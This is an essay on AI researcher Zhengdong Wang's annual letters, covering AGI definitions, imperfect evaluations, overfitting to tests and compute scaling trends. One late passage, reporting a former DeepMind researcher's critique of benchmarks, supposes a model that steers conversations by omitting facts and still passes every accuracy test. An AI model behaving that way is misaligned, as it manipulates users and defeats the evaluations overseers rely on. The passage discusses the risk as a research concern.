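# Zhengdong Wang's annual letters on AI progress

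## The author, the letters and the earliest views

Zhengdong Wang is an AI researcher in London at Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory. At the end of each year he posts a long letter on his website about what AI systems became able to do that year, how researchers got them to do it, and what he has changed his mind about. He writes for himself, not for his employer ("Views mine", *2024 letter*).

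Wang's largest change of mind is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which here means AI that matches people across most intellectual work. A system that could do an accountant's job one month and a chemist's the next would be much closer to AGI than a program that beats everyone at chess but can do nothing else. In Jackson Dahl's *AI's Reluctant Believer* (2026), an interview for the podcast Dialectic, Wang said he used to think AGI would not happen in his lifetime and now thinks it will.

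### Research career

Wang seems to have begun full-time research in London in about 2021. In December 2024 he said he had spent three years in the city and three years in one full-time occupation. According to Dahl, Wang had been a research engineer for five years by 2026.

Most of the published work with his name on it concerns agents, programs that act in an environment instead of only answering questions. He is one of many people credited on *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds* (2024), which describes how a DeepMind team trained agents to follow plain-language instructions in a range of 3D worlds and video games. He also worked on the successor system, which *SIMA 2* (Bolton, Lerchner and colleagues, 2025) presents as a generalist agent for virtual worlds. That paper credits 65 people alphabetically by first name, so the list doesn't show who did what.

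In between, in December 2024, DeepMind released Mariner, an agent that operates a web browser. To check quickly whether a new version of an agent is better than the last, developers use an evaluation, or eval, which is a fixed test with a score. Wang's team used WebVoyager, a set of everyday web tasks, such as finding a baked salmon recipe that takes less than 30 minutes and has at least a four-star rating. Wang reports that Mariner had the best results on WebVoyager at the time, and that the team gained 7 percent by moving from a single agent to tree search, in which the system explores several possible sequences of actions before choosing one.

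Tree search increases compute, the amount of calculation used to train or run a model. An agent that explores ten ways of booking a hotel room does roughly ten times the calculation of an agent that tries one. Wang built his 2024 letter around evaluations and his 2025 letter around compute. He had worked with both daily in his job before he made general arguments about them.

At the end of 2025 Wang was about to join a DeepMind team that studies the world after AGI, according to Erdscribe's *2025 Letter*, an online summary of that year's letter. The summary needs some caution, because it places his decision to join DeepMind after ChatGPT became popular, a year or so later than his own count of years in London suggests. The team certainly exists, since DeepMind advertised a London post on it in March 2026. That advertisement, *Research Scientist, Post-AGI Research* (2026), listed the team's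 subjects as new scaling laws, ways of testing systems that outperform people, and numerical forecasts of AI progress. Another advertisement, which 404 Media covered in *Google DeepMind Is Hiring a 'Post-AGI' Research Scientist*, listed more social subjects, including economics, law, education and machine consciousness.

### The form of the letters

Wang posted the 2024 letter on 29 December 2024 and the 2025 letter on 30 December 2025. The series almost certainly began with a letter for 2022, which would make four letters by the end of 2025. He says he has copied the writer Dan Wang since 2022, and in the 2024 letter he mentions a television review he wrote "two years ago" and a hopeful view of his own habits from "last year".

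Zhengdong Wang calls Dan Wang's annual letters on Chinese society "the whole inspiration" for his own. Dan Wang used to analyse China's technology industry for a research firm and is now a fellow at Stanford's Hoover History Lab. New Books Network dates his letters to 2017–2023 in its notes on his book *Breakneck*. The *2023 letter*, which Zhengdong Wang quotes, shows what he borrowed. It is a "year in review" that begins with a 100-kilometre walk through northern Thailand and praise for the food. It then describes the young Chinese emigrants Dan Wang met in Chiang Mai and explains why their country's economy and politics had disappointed them.

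Dan Wang's travel writing leads into his argument, since the walk ends in the city where he talks to the emigrants. Zhengdong Wang mostly keeps travel and argument separate. About half of his 2024 letter is an essay on AI. He then thanks eleven people for discussing the essay and reading drafts, and Emergent Ventures, a grant programme, for general support. The rest of the letter covers science fiction, novels, a cartoon series, a year of travel, the case for eating in Taiwan rather than Japan, life in London, and his difficulties with concentration. Some of this still relates to AI. For instance, he sorts the science fiction partly by whether the author has thought through how a new technology would change a society or has only added it to a familiar plot.

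Wang describes the letter as the only deadline he sets himself each year, and says it pushes him to do more interesting things in the months before. The letters also help readers check his judgement, because each one records what he believed on a known date, before the next year's models came out. His tone makes this harder. He writes with invented characters, film parodies and jokes, and will put a serious forecast next to one he may not quite mean.

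### What he thought in 2022 and 2023

His later writing includes little about what he thought of AI in 2022. In the 2024 letter, he recalls that two years earlier he disliked Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*, a novel in which a few brilliant people calculate the future course of history. He supports that dislike with a passage from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who thought it grotesque to claim an infallible scientific key to human affairs, and remarks that people are trying again with more data and compute. So he already doubted in 2022 that societies could be predicted, and still did in 2024.

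He was more unsure than dismissive about AI itself. He writes in 2024 that he used to be uncertain whether AI would prove new theorems or control dexterous robots in his lifetime. That matches what he told Dahl about AGI, though neither the earlier uncertainty nor the remark to Dahl is dated.

One clear statement remains from the 2023 letter. Wang wrote that he could "more and more" see a world that builds "a machine that people agree is AGI" before anyone writes a definition that people agree on. He and Dahl returned to this statement in their interview, the 53rd episode of Dialectic, which came out in 2026, no later than the start of August. Dahl had sought Wang out after reading the 2025 letter. He condensed their two-hour conversation into 23 lessons, the seventh of which includes the line from 2023. The lessons combine short quotations with Dahl's paraphrase, so the quotations are better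 evidence of Wang's views than the sentences around them.

### Building AGI before defining it

This claim about the order of two events is fairly plausible, because people often sort cases correctly without being able to state the rule they are using. Readers agree that certain novels are classics, for example, though nobody has a test for a classic. *agi (disambiguation)*, an essay on jasmi.news, describes a similar view held by a friend of the writer, who thought that we will know AGI when we see it. He compared this to the American obscenity case in which a judge declined to define obscenity and said much the same.

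Written definitions of AGI have a poor record. Someone names a task that seems to require general intelligence, a machine does it, and people decide the task was narrower than they had thought. This happened with chess and with the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. In *Levels of AGI* (2023), a position paper, DeepMind researchers observe that language models already pass some versions of the test, and that it often shows how easy people are to fool. They propose defining AGI by what a system can do, regardless of whether it thinks. Wang is more pessimistic. He told Dahl that defining AGI is "possibly hopeless", given that people have been writing books about distinctions for thousands of years. If people drop each definition once a system meets it, and systems keep improving, AGI could well arrive before people agree on what it is.

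The problem is the word "agree". People who move the goalposts after every success can do so again when the supposed AGI arrives, and in Dahl's account of the interview they do so indefinitely. Anna Ivanova, a psychologist at Georgia Tech, described a panel discussion to IEEE Spectrum for an article on whether we will know AGI when we see it. When the moderator asked when AGI would come, one speaker said it might never happen and another said it already had, though both were presumably judging the same systems. For Wang to be right, systems would have to become so good that doubters can no longer find shortcomings, and it is hard to say in advance whether that will happen.

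Neither of the two events has clearly happened yet. In May 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, still put AGI up to four years away, according to Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026). As for a definition, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) proposed in *A Definition of AGI* that AGI means matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The 33 people who wrote the paper include Yoshua Bengio, a founder of modern AI research who now warns of its dangers, and Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of companies' claims about language models. Agreement among such a mixed group is slight evidence against Wang's pessimism about definitions, though one paper is far from general agreement.

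Even if he has the order right, without a definition nobody can check a forecast or enforce a safety threshold that uses the word. If Hassabis and a critic disagree in 2030 about whether AGI has arrived, they will have no way to settle it. If a company promises stricter security before it builds AGI, it can always say that it has not built AGI yet. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* makes the general point that announcements about AGI and claims about its risks are hard to interpret without a consensus on the term. The objection also applies to Wang's own forecast, since he now expects AGI in his lifetime but thinks people may never define it.

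His later work suggests a reply, which is to name a specific test instead of using the term "AGI". In the 2024 letter he proposes describing progress by the evaluations that models pass, which he calls "the model does the eval". Two people who disagree about what AGI is can still predict whether an agent will finish 95 out of 100 WebVoyager tasks by a certain date, and check the result afterwards. The post-AGI team's benchmarks and numerical forecasts fit this approach. IEEE Spectrum similarly advises that in most cases the term should come with an asterisk and a benchmark.

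This solves much of the problem for forecasts, but less of it for safety thresholds. Two forecasters can use any test they both accept, but a threshold has to detect the danger itself, and Wang argues that researchers' tests are imperfect because they have to be quick and easy to score. A model might score below the agreed limit on a hacking test and still be able to break into a hospital's network by a method that nobody thought to test.

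The reply is also in some tension with the claim it is supposed to defend. In 2024 Wang predicted that AI will fall short on every capability that people struggle to state. AGI is surely one of those if defining it is close to hopeless, yet in 2023 he expected people to build it first and define it later. The two views are compatible if AGI is a very large set of tests, each of which somebody can state, even though nobody can state what they add up to. People might then agree that a machine is AGI simply because it had passed nearly every test they could think of.

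## The 2024 letter: what it means for a model to have a capability

In 2024 the main AI laboratories advertised their new models more for what they could do than for their size. Gemini and Claude could take in more than a million tokens (words or pieces of words) at once, enough to find a moment in a film from a line drawing of it. OpenAI's o1 and o3 did extra computation on a problem before answering, and matched the best people on mathematics and coding tests. Wang opens the *2024 letter* by asking what it means to give a model a capability like these, and how to do it.

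He asks because people who accept the same results draw very different conclusions from them. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, had written that superintelligence might be a few thousand days away. The mathematician Terence Tao thought that o1-preview, an early version of o1, was a few iterations short of a competent graduate student. Both think that AI can solve hard mathematics problems and that an AI that could reason about anything would be very useful in research. They disagree about how far solving hard mathematics problems shows that a model can reason about anything. A model could solve every problem in a competition and still be no help in deciding what to work on next.

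Wang also pairs Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who expected AI to fit a century of scientific progress into a decade, with Matt Clancy, an economist who is optimistic about AI but doubts that technology spreads so fast. Both expect AI to act in the real world soon, and both agree that progress would speed up if economists could count AI systems as workers instead of equipment. They disagree about whether an agent that can fill in a spreadsheet and book a hotel is anywhere near being a worker in that sense.

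More test results won't settle either dispute, because neither side doubts the results. Clancy had read Amodei's long essay and did not think the two of them would change each other's minds much. He thinks people fall back on intuitions built up over years when theories can't settle a question. Wang therefore shows readers what researchers measure instead of trying to convert anyone.

### Why researchers rely on imperfect tests

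Wang imagines a young researcher at DeepMind's London office who has trained one model on Wikipedia and another on Reddit comments, and wants to know which is better. He could compare chess programs by counting wins, but "better" is vague for language models, and he needs an answer before he can plan his next experiment.

The researcher's first idea is to release each model to the public and watch the company's share price, since a higher share price is what some of his colleagues ultimately want. His boss prefers the SAT, the American college entrance exam, which gives a number and is quick to mark. The Wikipedia model gets a perfect score, so the researcher releases it, and it flops because it is boring. The public would have loved the Reddit model. Watching the share price takes too long, but it measures what the company wants, which the SAT does not.

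Real tests involve the same trade-off. Wang describes them as legible, fast and imperfect. A legible test gives a public number that everyone can compare, and a fast one gives it in time for the next decision. Those two requirements make tests imperfect because the things people care about most, such as whether users will still like a model after a month, take time and judgement to assess. Jason Wei, who has built several tests that the big laboratories use, describes similar requirements in *Successful language model evals*. He can't think of a great test that lacks a single-number score. He also thinks BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, was informative but failed to catch on because it was such a pain to run.

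Wang's main example is MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a multiple-choice exam on many subjects. One question is about which of four meals needs the most land to produce, and another is about how many times a doctor should try to insert a tube into a patient's vein before calling a senior colleague. By the end of 2024, the leading models got 80 to 90 percent right. Wang thinks a model that understood language could hardly fail MMLU, but that passing it doesn't prove understanding. Yet a researcher who uses the score every day to choose between models treats it as almost enough to show understanding, whatever he believes. Outsiders, most of whom have never read the questions, assume a higher score means better understanding.

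The claim that understanding guarantees a pass is too strong. A fluent English speaker who had never studied medicine or moral philosophy would get many of the questions wrong. Wang avoids this problem by supposing that the test-taker can look up the answers, but then the exam also measures research skills. MMLU measures language understanding even less well than he allows.

Researchers say a model is overfitting when it fits its training data so closely that it does worse on new examples. Wang is more concerned with overfitting to a test, which happens when the score rises but the ability it is meant to measure does not. A student who memorises last year's answers is overfitting to data, and new questions will reveal it. But if he becomes excellent at all SAT questions without reasoning any better elsewhere, he has overfitted to the test, and he will do well on new SAT questions too. Commercial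 pressure makes this worse. Wang says no major laboratory had released a model that failed to improve on MMLU, because critics would notice only that the score had dropped.

This makes the choice of test very important. Wang suggests that AI researchers may only be doing AI research when they choose the evaluation, and that the rest of the time "they're just optimizing a number". He repeated the point in his 2026 interview with Dahl, where he compared AI models to a "super laser" that solves whatever people focus it on. He also called AI that improves itself "just some kind of meta-search", which puts off the question of what makes a good test. Wei similarly thinks a key part of a team leader's job is to decide which test the team should optimize.

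### From chess to ARC-AGI

Chess turned out to need less general intelligence than researchers had expected, and in late 2024 people asked whether the same was true of mathematics. o3 got nearly full marks on AIME, a hard American mathematics competition for school students. People could conclude either that models were more capable or that AIME was a narrower test than they had thought.

People who can solve hard mathematics problems can usually do easier things too, so a hard test ranks them fairly well. Models are less predictable, and in July 2024 some that could solve hard problems failed to identify 9.11 as less than 9.9. Wang has two invented pundits debate such gaps. One thinks they will keep turning up however many the developers fix. The other replies that developers can add the 9.11 question to the test, and the next model will get it right along with everything else. This reply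 is convincing if fixing one gap tends to fix others, but much less so if each has to be fixed separately.

Some people choose between these views according to which side is winning. In June 2024 François Chollet presented ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that require basic ideas such as geometry but no acquired knowledge, as the only benchmark that measures progress towards general intelligence. Models scored badly, and AI enthusiasts dismissed the test as narrow. When o3 scored above the human level in December, they embraced the test, while Chollet reminded them that he had never said passing it would mean AGI. Harder versions followed, and in August 2026 the newsletter Latent Space reported a score of 95.5 percent on the third version.

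Wang's remedy comes from *Moneyball*, a film in which a baseball team stops choosing players by looks and reputation and signs those who get on base most often. He rewrites its scenes so that the scouts discuss Mariner, the web-browsing agent he worked on, and care only about its WebVoyager score. "He gets on base" becomes "the model does the eval". Both pundits can agree that a model passed a test, and that the capability would matter if the model had it. They can then argue openly about the link between the test and the capability.

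That clarifies the argument but doesn't settle it. In baseball, getting on base was worth measuring because it helped teams win. An employer considering giving her accounts to an agent with a high WebVoyager score still needs to know whether the score predicts good bookkeeping, which is what the pundits were arguing about.

### The two conclusions

Wang's first conclusion is that AI will pass every test people can state. He relies on Demis Hassabis's three criteria for a problem that suits AI: an enormous number of possible combinations to search, a clear objective to score them against, and plenty of data or an efficient simulator. Go meets all three, because there are too many possible games to examine them all, every game has a winner, and a program can play itself indefinitely.

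Wang thinks people can make many other problems fit. A piece of writing is a sequence of tokens from a fixed list, so producing one is a search through combinations, and the same could be true of steps in a proof or actions on a computer. Simulated environments can supply missing data. Finding a clear objective is the hard part, but once researchers agree on one, they work at it until they succeed. Wang sees Moore's law as an objective of this kind, which chip makers set themselves and then met.

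He also thinks the method hardly matters and "any sensible recipe will do". As evidence he quotes Noam Brown of OpenAI, who said that one thing his team tried was letting the model think for longer, and Amodei, who said that Claude needed little extra training to operate a computer from screenshots. Both were describing projects that worked. Teams rarely give interviews about sensible methods that failed, so these examples make progress look easier than it is.

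His second conclusion is that AI "will fall short on every capability we struggle to state". Part of the reason is that people often can't say how they do something. For example, researchers can describe how to run a scaling-law study, which measures how a model's error falls as its size, data and compute grow, but they can't describe how Kaplan and colleagues thought of applying scaling laws to AI.

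Wang calls the other reason Hayekian, after the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that prices bring together knowledge that no central planner could collect. Some standards only emerge through use. Nobody knows exactly what a house is worth until people bid for it. Nobody knows whether a novel is a classic until people have been reading it for decades, and what they want from novels may change in that time, so researchers can't use this standard as a test.

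### The predictions in late 2026

In the letter, Wang expected new theorems from AI "very soon", along with dexterous robots and the "highly accurate isolation of biological effects". He asked, apparently half-joking, why not predict all of it for 2025.

He was right about theorems. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. He had found the proof with Anthropic's Claude, and it was 17 million lines long, written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day, after volunteers had confirmed that it proved exactly the statement already in Lean's standard library and had run it through several independent checkers. This check was an almost perfect example of a test that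 is legible and fast.

There had been another such result in September, when an internal OpenAI model proved that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid, as Guillen explains in *Happy, those able to know the causes of things* (2026). That week 25 Fields medalists, including Tao, declared in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026) that language models can solve major open problems in many fields of mathematics. Results of this size came only a year later than Wang's half-serious date.

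The disagreement he started from persists. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) describes Google's leaders as signalling that AGI is within reach. Tao, in the slides for an October talk, *Math 2.0* (2026), calls AI astounding in some directions and inadequate in others. He attributes its success in mathematics to proofs being verifiable, digital and backed by a large literature, a list close to Hassabis's. He says it does much worse on tasks that are subjective, depend on the physical world or lack data. De Toffoli and Duede also take up the chess comparison in *After Math* (2026), where they discuss whether AI is about to "solve" mathematics in the way people say it solved chess.

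Tao adds that solving problems was only a proxy for the deeper aims of mathematics, and that the proxy has stopped working now that proofs are plentiful. This is Wang's overfitting to a test, on the scale of a whole discipline. With the Riemann proof, for example, mathematicians knew that the hypothesis was true before they had a readable account of why. Michael Rubinstein, who checked the proof independently, has been drafting a guide in ordinary mathematical language, which he posts on his page *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). On 22 November the draft was 265 pages long and still relied on thirteen statements that it did not prove.

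Robots have done less well. *Robots are finally folding towels* (DeGeurin, 2026) describes a robot from the French company Gobano Robotics that only folds towels. It worked an 18-hour shift in an industrial laundry with a 99.5 percent success rate, at 68 percent of a human worker's pace. A humanoid robot has run 100 metres in 8.64 seconds, faster than Usain Bolt, but no robot can reliably do the laundry from basket to ironing board, as Wai-keung Fung points out in *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* (The Conversation, 2026). Newman writes in *14 Reasons Robotics is Hard* (2026) that most robots are still confined to test sites and demonstration videos, and that a video may show the one success in a hundred attempts.

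Wang never said how dexterous a robot had to be, so he could count the towels as a success. By any demanding standard, though, "very soon" was too optimistic. Doing the laundry is an easy test to describe, but each attempt takes hours and needs a real shirt. The forecast about biology is too vague to score, and experiments there are also slow. *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026) reports that in a survey of 637 scientists, respondents said AI saved them about seven hours a week, while nearly half had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. The first conclusion has held up best where answers are easy to check.

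Wang's clearest success is his prediction that models would soon master RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks such as making a piece of code run faster. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* page, models from 2024 passed less than 10 percent of the time, while Claude Opus 4.6, released in early 2026, passed 97 percent of the time. METR, the organisation that built RE-Bench, also has a collection of longer tasks, and its *February 2026 progress report* describes even the expanded version as nearly saturated.

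He also correctly predicted much confusion about whether models were automating research or only speeding up its routine parts. A METR researcher describes in *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026) how Opus 4.6 got top marks on the tests Anthropic had used to rule out dangerous abilities. Anthropic then asked 16 of its researchers whether the model could fully replace a junior colleague, and they said no. By July, a public statement reprinted by Anthropic's Jack Clark said that leading companies "could be close to automating AI research".

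Research insight is harder to judge, because people have started to write tests for it. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gives a model a fixed research problem and measures how much compute it needs for its experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best human experts with less than half their compute, at about a thirtieth of the cost. Models do worse when they have to choose or judge the problem themselves. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared models with a leading political scientist and found that the newest ones designed better studies than his published work but mostly failed to pick better questions. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could predict which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60 percent of the time, compared with about 77 percent for human researchers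 and 50 percent for guessing.

Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, gave models the research literature up to 2025 and compared their proposals with what people published in 2026. The models got the broad directions right but fell far behind on concrete approaches. The test has a flaw, since a model with a better idea than anyone in the field would lose marks for it. Still, the four studies support Wang's view. Models do best when someone else has set the problem and the answer can be scored, and worst when they have to decide what is worth doing.

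His forecasts about writing and law can't be judged yet. He predicted that AI would fall short on "classic writing as we agree on it", even as it mastered every step of writing. He had little evidence for this. o1 scored much higher than GPT-4o in mathematics but barely higher in AP English, an American school exam, and OpenAI published no humanities scores for o3. By his own account, a book needs decades of readers to become a classic, so no AI novel from 2025 could have proved him wrong yet.

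On law, he predicted that Amodei would not live to see AI make the legal system more impartial by repeating broad judgements mechanically. His reason here is different. He thinks people have plenty of definitions of justice and don't trust each other's. A parole board could easily test a model on how many of the prisoners it releases reoffend, but people who think parole should depend on remorse would not accept a good score as justice. Wang may well be right, but his prediction is more about what people will accept than about what AI can do.

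### Whether the second conclusion can fail

Suppose that by 2030 a model chooses research questions better than any professor. Wang could say that somebody must have found a way to state what a good question is, so the model has only confirmed his first conclusion. If he can reclassify every success this way, no evidence could count against his second. He can avoid this problem by naming the hard capabilities in advance, which he partly did, though his general rule is still much harder to refute than his examples. If AI shows real research insight, for instance, his 2024 forecast about insight was wrong, even if people have since invented tests for it.

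Whether the conclusion holds also depends on what "state" means. If it means writing down the rules, the conclusion was already false when he wrote it, because models conversed well though nobody could write down the rules of good conversation. As with AGI, people may recognise success without being able to define it, and Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher, builds tests on that basis. In a passage quoted by Willison (2025), Ng advises developers to change the test when a skilled human judge clearly prefers one system and the test doesn't score it higher, and he doesn't require the judge to explain the preference.

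The conclusion is more plausible if "state" means being able to judge success quickly and consistently. That reading fits the results on research taste, but it leaves out anything that experts recognise on sight. It is also hard to test. To get reliable answers, Baig and colleagues kept only the comparisons their researchers felt strongly confident about, but this removed the doubtful cases, where taste may matter most.

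Lun Wang, another DeepMind researcher, raised a different problem when he left the company in May 2026, though not in reply to the letter. Gizmodo's *Ex-Google DeepMind Researcher Warns Benchmarks Won't Save Us* quotes his argument that most tests rest on the assumption that the next model will be a stronger version of the current one. If it is a different kind of model, he argues, the tests will fail and nobody will notice. He imagines a model that learns to steer conversations by leaving out facts, yet passes every test of factual accuracy because everything it tells people is true.

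This counts against Zhengdong Wang's second conclusion, which assumes that models become good only at what researchers measure. He mentions an exception himself, which is that larger models used to gain several new abilities at once, such as learning a task from a few examples in the prompt, without developers working on each one. A model could become good at manipulation in the same way even if researchers had no test for it, and they would just find out later.

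Lun Wang proposes building tests that evolve along with the models. That will be expensive. The METR researcher estimates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks for comparison would alone take more than 3,200 hours of specialists' time and could easily cost over a million dollars. Models might master the tasks before the test was finished.

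## The 2025 letter: compute and becoming convinced

In 2024 Wang thought that researchers would beat any test they could state, and that the method hardly mattered. In his 2025 letter, he explains that this is because the compute behind AI keeps growing very quickly. As Dahl puts it, it would be stranger for AI progress to slow down than to continue.

### Feeling late

According to Erdscribe's summary, Wang felt late to computer vision in 2015, because AlexNet, the neural network that transformed image recognition, already existed. He felt late again in 2017, after AlphaGo had beaten the best Go players, and in 2020, when OpenAI released GPT-3. Each time most of the progress was still to come, and he concludes, according to the summary, that people are still "wildly early". Erdscribe is unreliable on dates, but Wang also wrote in the *2024 letter* that he felt late to the view that AI would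 soon reach its big scientific goals.

Anyone who joins an exponentially growing field will have this experience, because the past already looks enormous and they can't yet see the larger growth ahead. If the largest training run each year uses four times the compute of the year before, next year's run will use three times as much as the largest runs of every year so far combined.

The calculation gives the same result in every year that the growth lasts, including the second-to-last. Someone who joined just before the growth stopped would also have felt late, and would have been right. Wang's memories are good evidence that people misjudge exponential growth, but they can't show that this growth will continue, which depends on what drives it.

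### The Bitter Lesson and Moravec

Wang's explanation follows "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay by the AI researcher Rich Sutton. Sutton argued that general methods that use more compute, above all search and learning, keep beating methods built on human expertise. A programmer can spend years teaching a Go program what strong players know, only for it to lose to a program that learned by playing itself millions of times. Samuel Albanie, who works on AI evaluations, describes a similar experience in *Reflections on 2025*. He spent months at Oxford designing specialised networks for computer vision, and in early 2021 a simple system with far more training compute made them obsolete.

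Albanie calls this view "the Compute Theory of Everything". Dahl attributes the phrase to Wang, while MBI Deep Dives' *The Compute Theory of Everything*, an investor's newsletter that recommends both men's letters, says Albanie coined it. Albanie uses it as a heading but doesn't claim to have coined it. He also recommends "ZD's" writing on the subject and thanks ZD for comments on his draft. ZD is almost certainly Wang, since Dahl uses the same nickname and Albanie mentions ZD's talk of scaling laws and Isaiah Berlin. Albanie has the better claim to the phrase, but he and Wang probably developed the idea partly in conversation.

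The idea is about fifty years old. In a 1976 essay, "The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence", the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that the human optic nerve does about ten billion edge-detection operations a second. Albanie recounts that this was over a million times more than Stanford's computers could do, and that Moravec thought his colleagues were ignoring the gap. In a 1998 essay, Moravec estimated that matching the brain would take about 100 million MIPS (millions of instructions per second), and predicted that cheap machines would reach that speed in the 2020s.

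The second essay has some of the best evidence for the theory, because it covers a long period when researchers' compute didn't grow. In the passages that MBI Deep Dives quotes, Moravec explains that AI researchers worked with about one MIPS from 1960 to 1990, as budgets shrank and the number of research groups grew, and that progress was disappointing. The power available to a single program then rose to 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 by 1998, and machines began to read text and recognise speech. One program ran for five weeks on a 50-MIPS computer and proved a conjecture in algebra that mathematicians had failed to prove for sixty years.

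But progress also affects compute. By Moravec's own account, funders lost interest because the early programs were unimpressive, which left researchers with small computers. Today, impressive models attract the money that buys more chips. Compute and progress would therefore rise and fall together even if compute were only one of several causes of progress.

Moravec's figure for the brain is also very rough. A speaker in CBMM's *Advice for a (young) investigator in the first and last days*, a talk from an MIT centre that studies brains and machines, assumed that each synapse does one calculation per millisecond. That gives about 10²⁷ calculations in a lifetime, slightly more than the largest model's training had used. Spread over eighty years, it is about 4,000 times Moravec's rate. At recent rates, training compute grows 4,000-fold in five or six years, so even an error this large would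 shift a forecast based on Moravec's figure by only that long. The speaker also said that matching the brain's compute isn't sufficient for AI and probably isn't necessary.

### The thousandfold experiment

Wang had a shock similar to Albanie's. According to Erdscribe, he was at DeepMind when he gave an agent in a simulated world a thousand times more compute, and it moved so smoothly that he suspected a bug. He didn't think he could have controlled it that well himself. Summaries of the letter differ on who proposed the experiment.

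If training compute grows by a factor of four to five each year, a thousandfold increase takes between 4.3 and 5 years. In the experiment, Wang saw the whole increase in one step, so he didn't have time to get used to the agent's improvement, as he would have if he had watched it get slightly better every month.

This is still only one result, and without knowing how the agent did with ten or a hundred times more compute, nobody can tell whether it needed the full thousand. It is also easier to give a modest agent a thousand times more compute, because its team can borrow chips from a larger project, which the largest project's team can't do.

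Scaling laws don't predict that an agent will move smoothly. When Kaplan and colleagues measured them for language models in 2020, they found that a model's error in predicting text was proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05, so a thousandfold increase in compute cuts the error by about 29 percent. A reader commenting on Astral Codex Ten cites scaling laws for the view that intelligence seems proportional to "effective compute", which counts better methods as if they were extra compute. But the laws predict only error, and researchers have to test a model with 29 percent less error to find out what it can do.

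### The three trends

Erdscribe lists three trends that the letter combines. Chips improve, which makes compute cheaper. Developers use more compute for training each year. The resulting models have longer time horizons, meaning they can complete tasks that take a skilled person longer. A model's time horizon is usually measured as the length of task at which it succeeds half the time.

| Trend | Rate | Growth in five years |
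|---|---|---|
| Moore's law (transistor density) | doubles every 2 years | about 6-fold |
| Training compute | 4 to 5 times a year | about 1,000- to 3,100-fold |
| Time horizon, long-run rate | doubles every 7 months | about 380-fold |
| Time horizon, 2024–2025 rate | doubles about every 4 months | about 33,000-fold |

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel said on the Limitless Podcast that training compute has grown at a similar rate, about fourfold a year over the past decade. The last row comes from METR's measurements, as Albanie reports them. The best model's time horizon rose from roughly 5 minutes in early 2024 to 4 hours 49 minutes in late 2025, almost six doublings in under two years, though the later figure has a wide margin of error.

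The two time-horizon rates lead to very different forecasts. If the horizon doubled every seven months from late 2025, then by late 2030 an AI would have an even chance of finishing a job that takes a skilled person about eleven months of full-time work. If it doubled every four months, the job would be one that takes a person nearly eighty years, which is too long for anyone to measure directly.

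The trends also support one another less than they seem to. Moore's law accounts for only about a factor of 6 in the thousandfold growth in training compute. The remaining factor of about 180 must come from more chips, longer training runs and chips designed for AI. If that whole factor came from buying more chips at the same price, a training run that costs $1 billion now would cost $180 billion in five years.

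In a passage quoted in a blog post, *2025 letter by Zhengdong Wang*, Wang draws support from Herbert Simon, a winner of the Turing Award and the Nobel Prize in economics who saw firms as information processors. Like computers, firms have limited cognitive power. They also have learning curves, so the cost of each unit falls predictably as their total production rises. Wang suggests extending the trend before Moore's law back 400 years, to the invention of the joint-stock company.

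Costs on a learning curve fall as production accumulates, not simply as time passes. If an aircraft maker's costs fall by a fifth whenever its total output doubles, they stop falling when airlines stop ordering planes. So Simon's learning curves are a reason to expect cheaper compute only as long as somebody keeps buying much more of it.

### Whether the trends can continue

Part of Wang's answer comes from the *2024 letter*, which treats Moore's law as a target. When chip makers could no longer raise clock speeds, they put several processors on one chip. He thinks the gains from larger training runs would also have levelled off if Chinchilla, a later DeepMind study, hadn't corrected a mistake in how Kaplan and colleagues trained their models. These trends, he writes, were "never physical laws we couldn't rewrite to maintain". Moravec saw the same pressure to keep up in the computer industry,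 where companies that fell behind the expected pace lost business.

People can also work hard to sustain a trend and fail. Airliners got faster for decades, but most now fly no faster than in the 1960s, even though passengers would still like to arrive sooner. Because the trend stopped, nobody remembers it as a "law". Even the chip example is mixed, because anyone who predicted that clock speeds would keep rising was wrong, while computing as a whole kept improving. AI could likewise keep improving after one of the three trends in the table ends.

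Power may be a tighter limit than money. Companies were planning data centres that draw one gigawatt, enough for a small city. If chips became more energy-efficient only at the pace of Moore's law, a thousandfold increase in compute from there would take about 180 gigawatts, roughly five times Britain's average electricity use. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, in *mp's shortform*, expected 100 to 400 times more compute by 2029–2031, with growth slowing sometime between 2027 and 2032. That implies growth of about three times a year, already below the rate Wang relies on. The commenter also thought that the recent gains from giving a larger share of compute to training on problems with checkable answers had mostly run out in 2025.

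Wang wrote in 2024 that reports of a data shortage were greatly exaggerated, since companies will pay for more. He had been much less confident in 2023, when he and Arjun Ramani published the essay *Why Transformative Artificial Intelligence Is Really, Really Hard to Achieve*. They considered synthetic data an open problem and thought that even a hundred times more compute would not guarantee abilities that seemed like magic compared with existing ones. They expected progress to keep depending on scientific breakthroughs.

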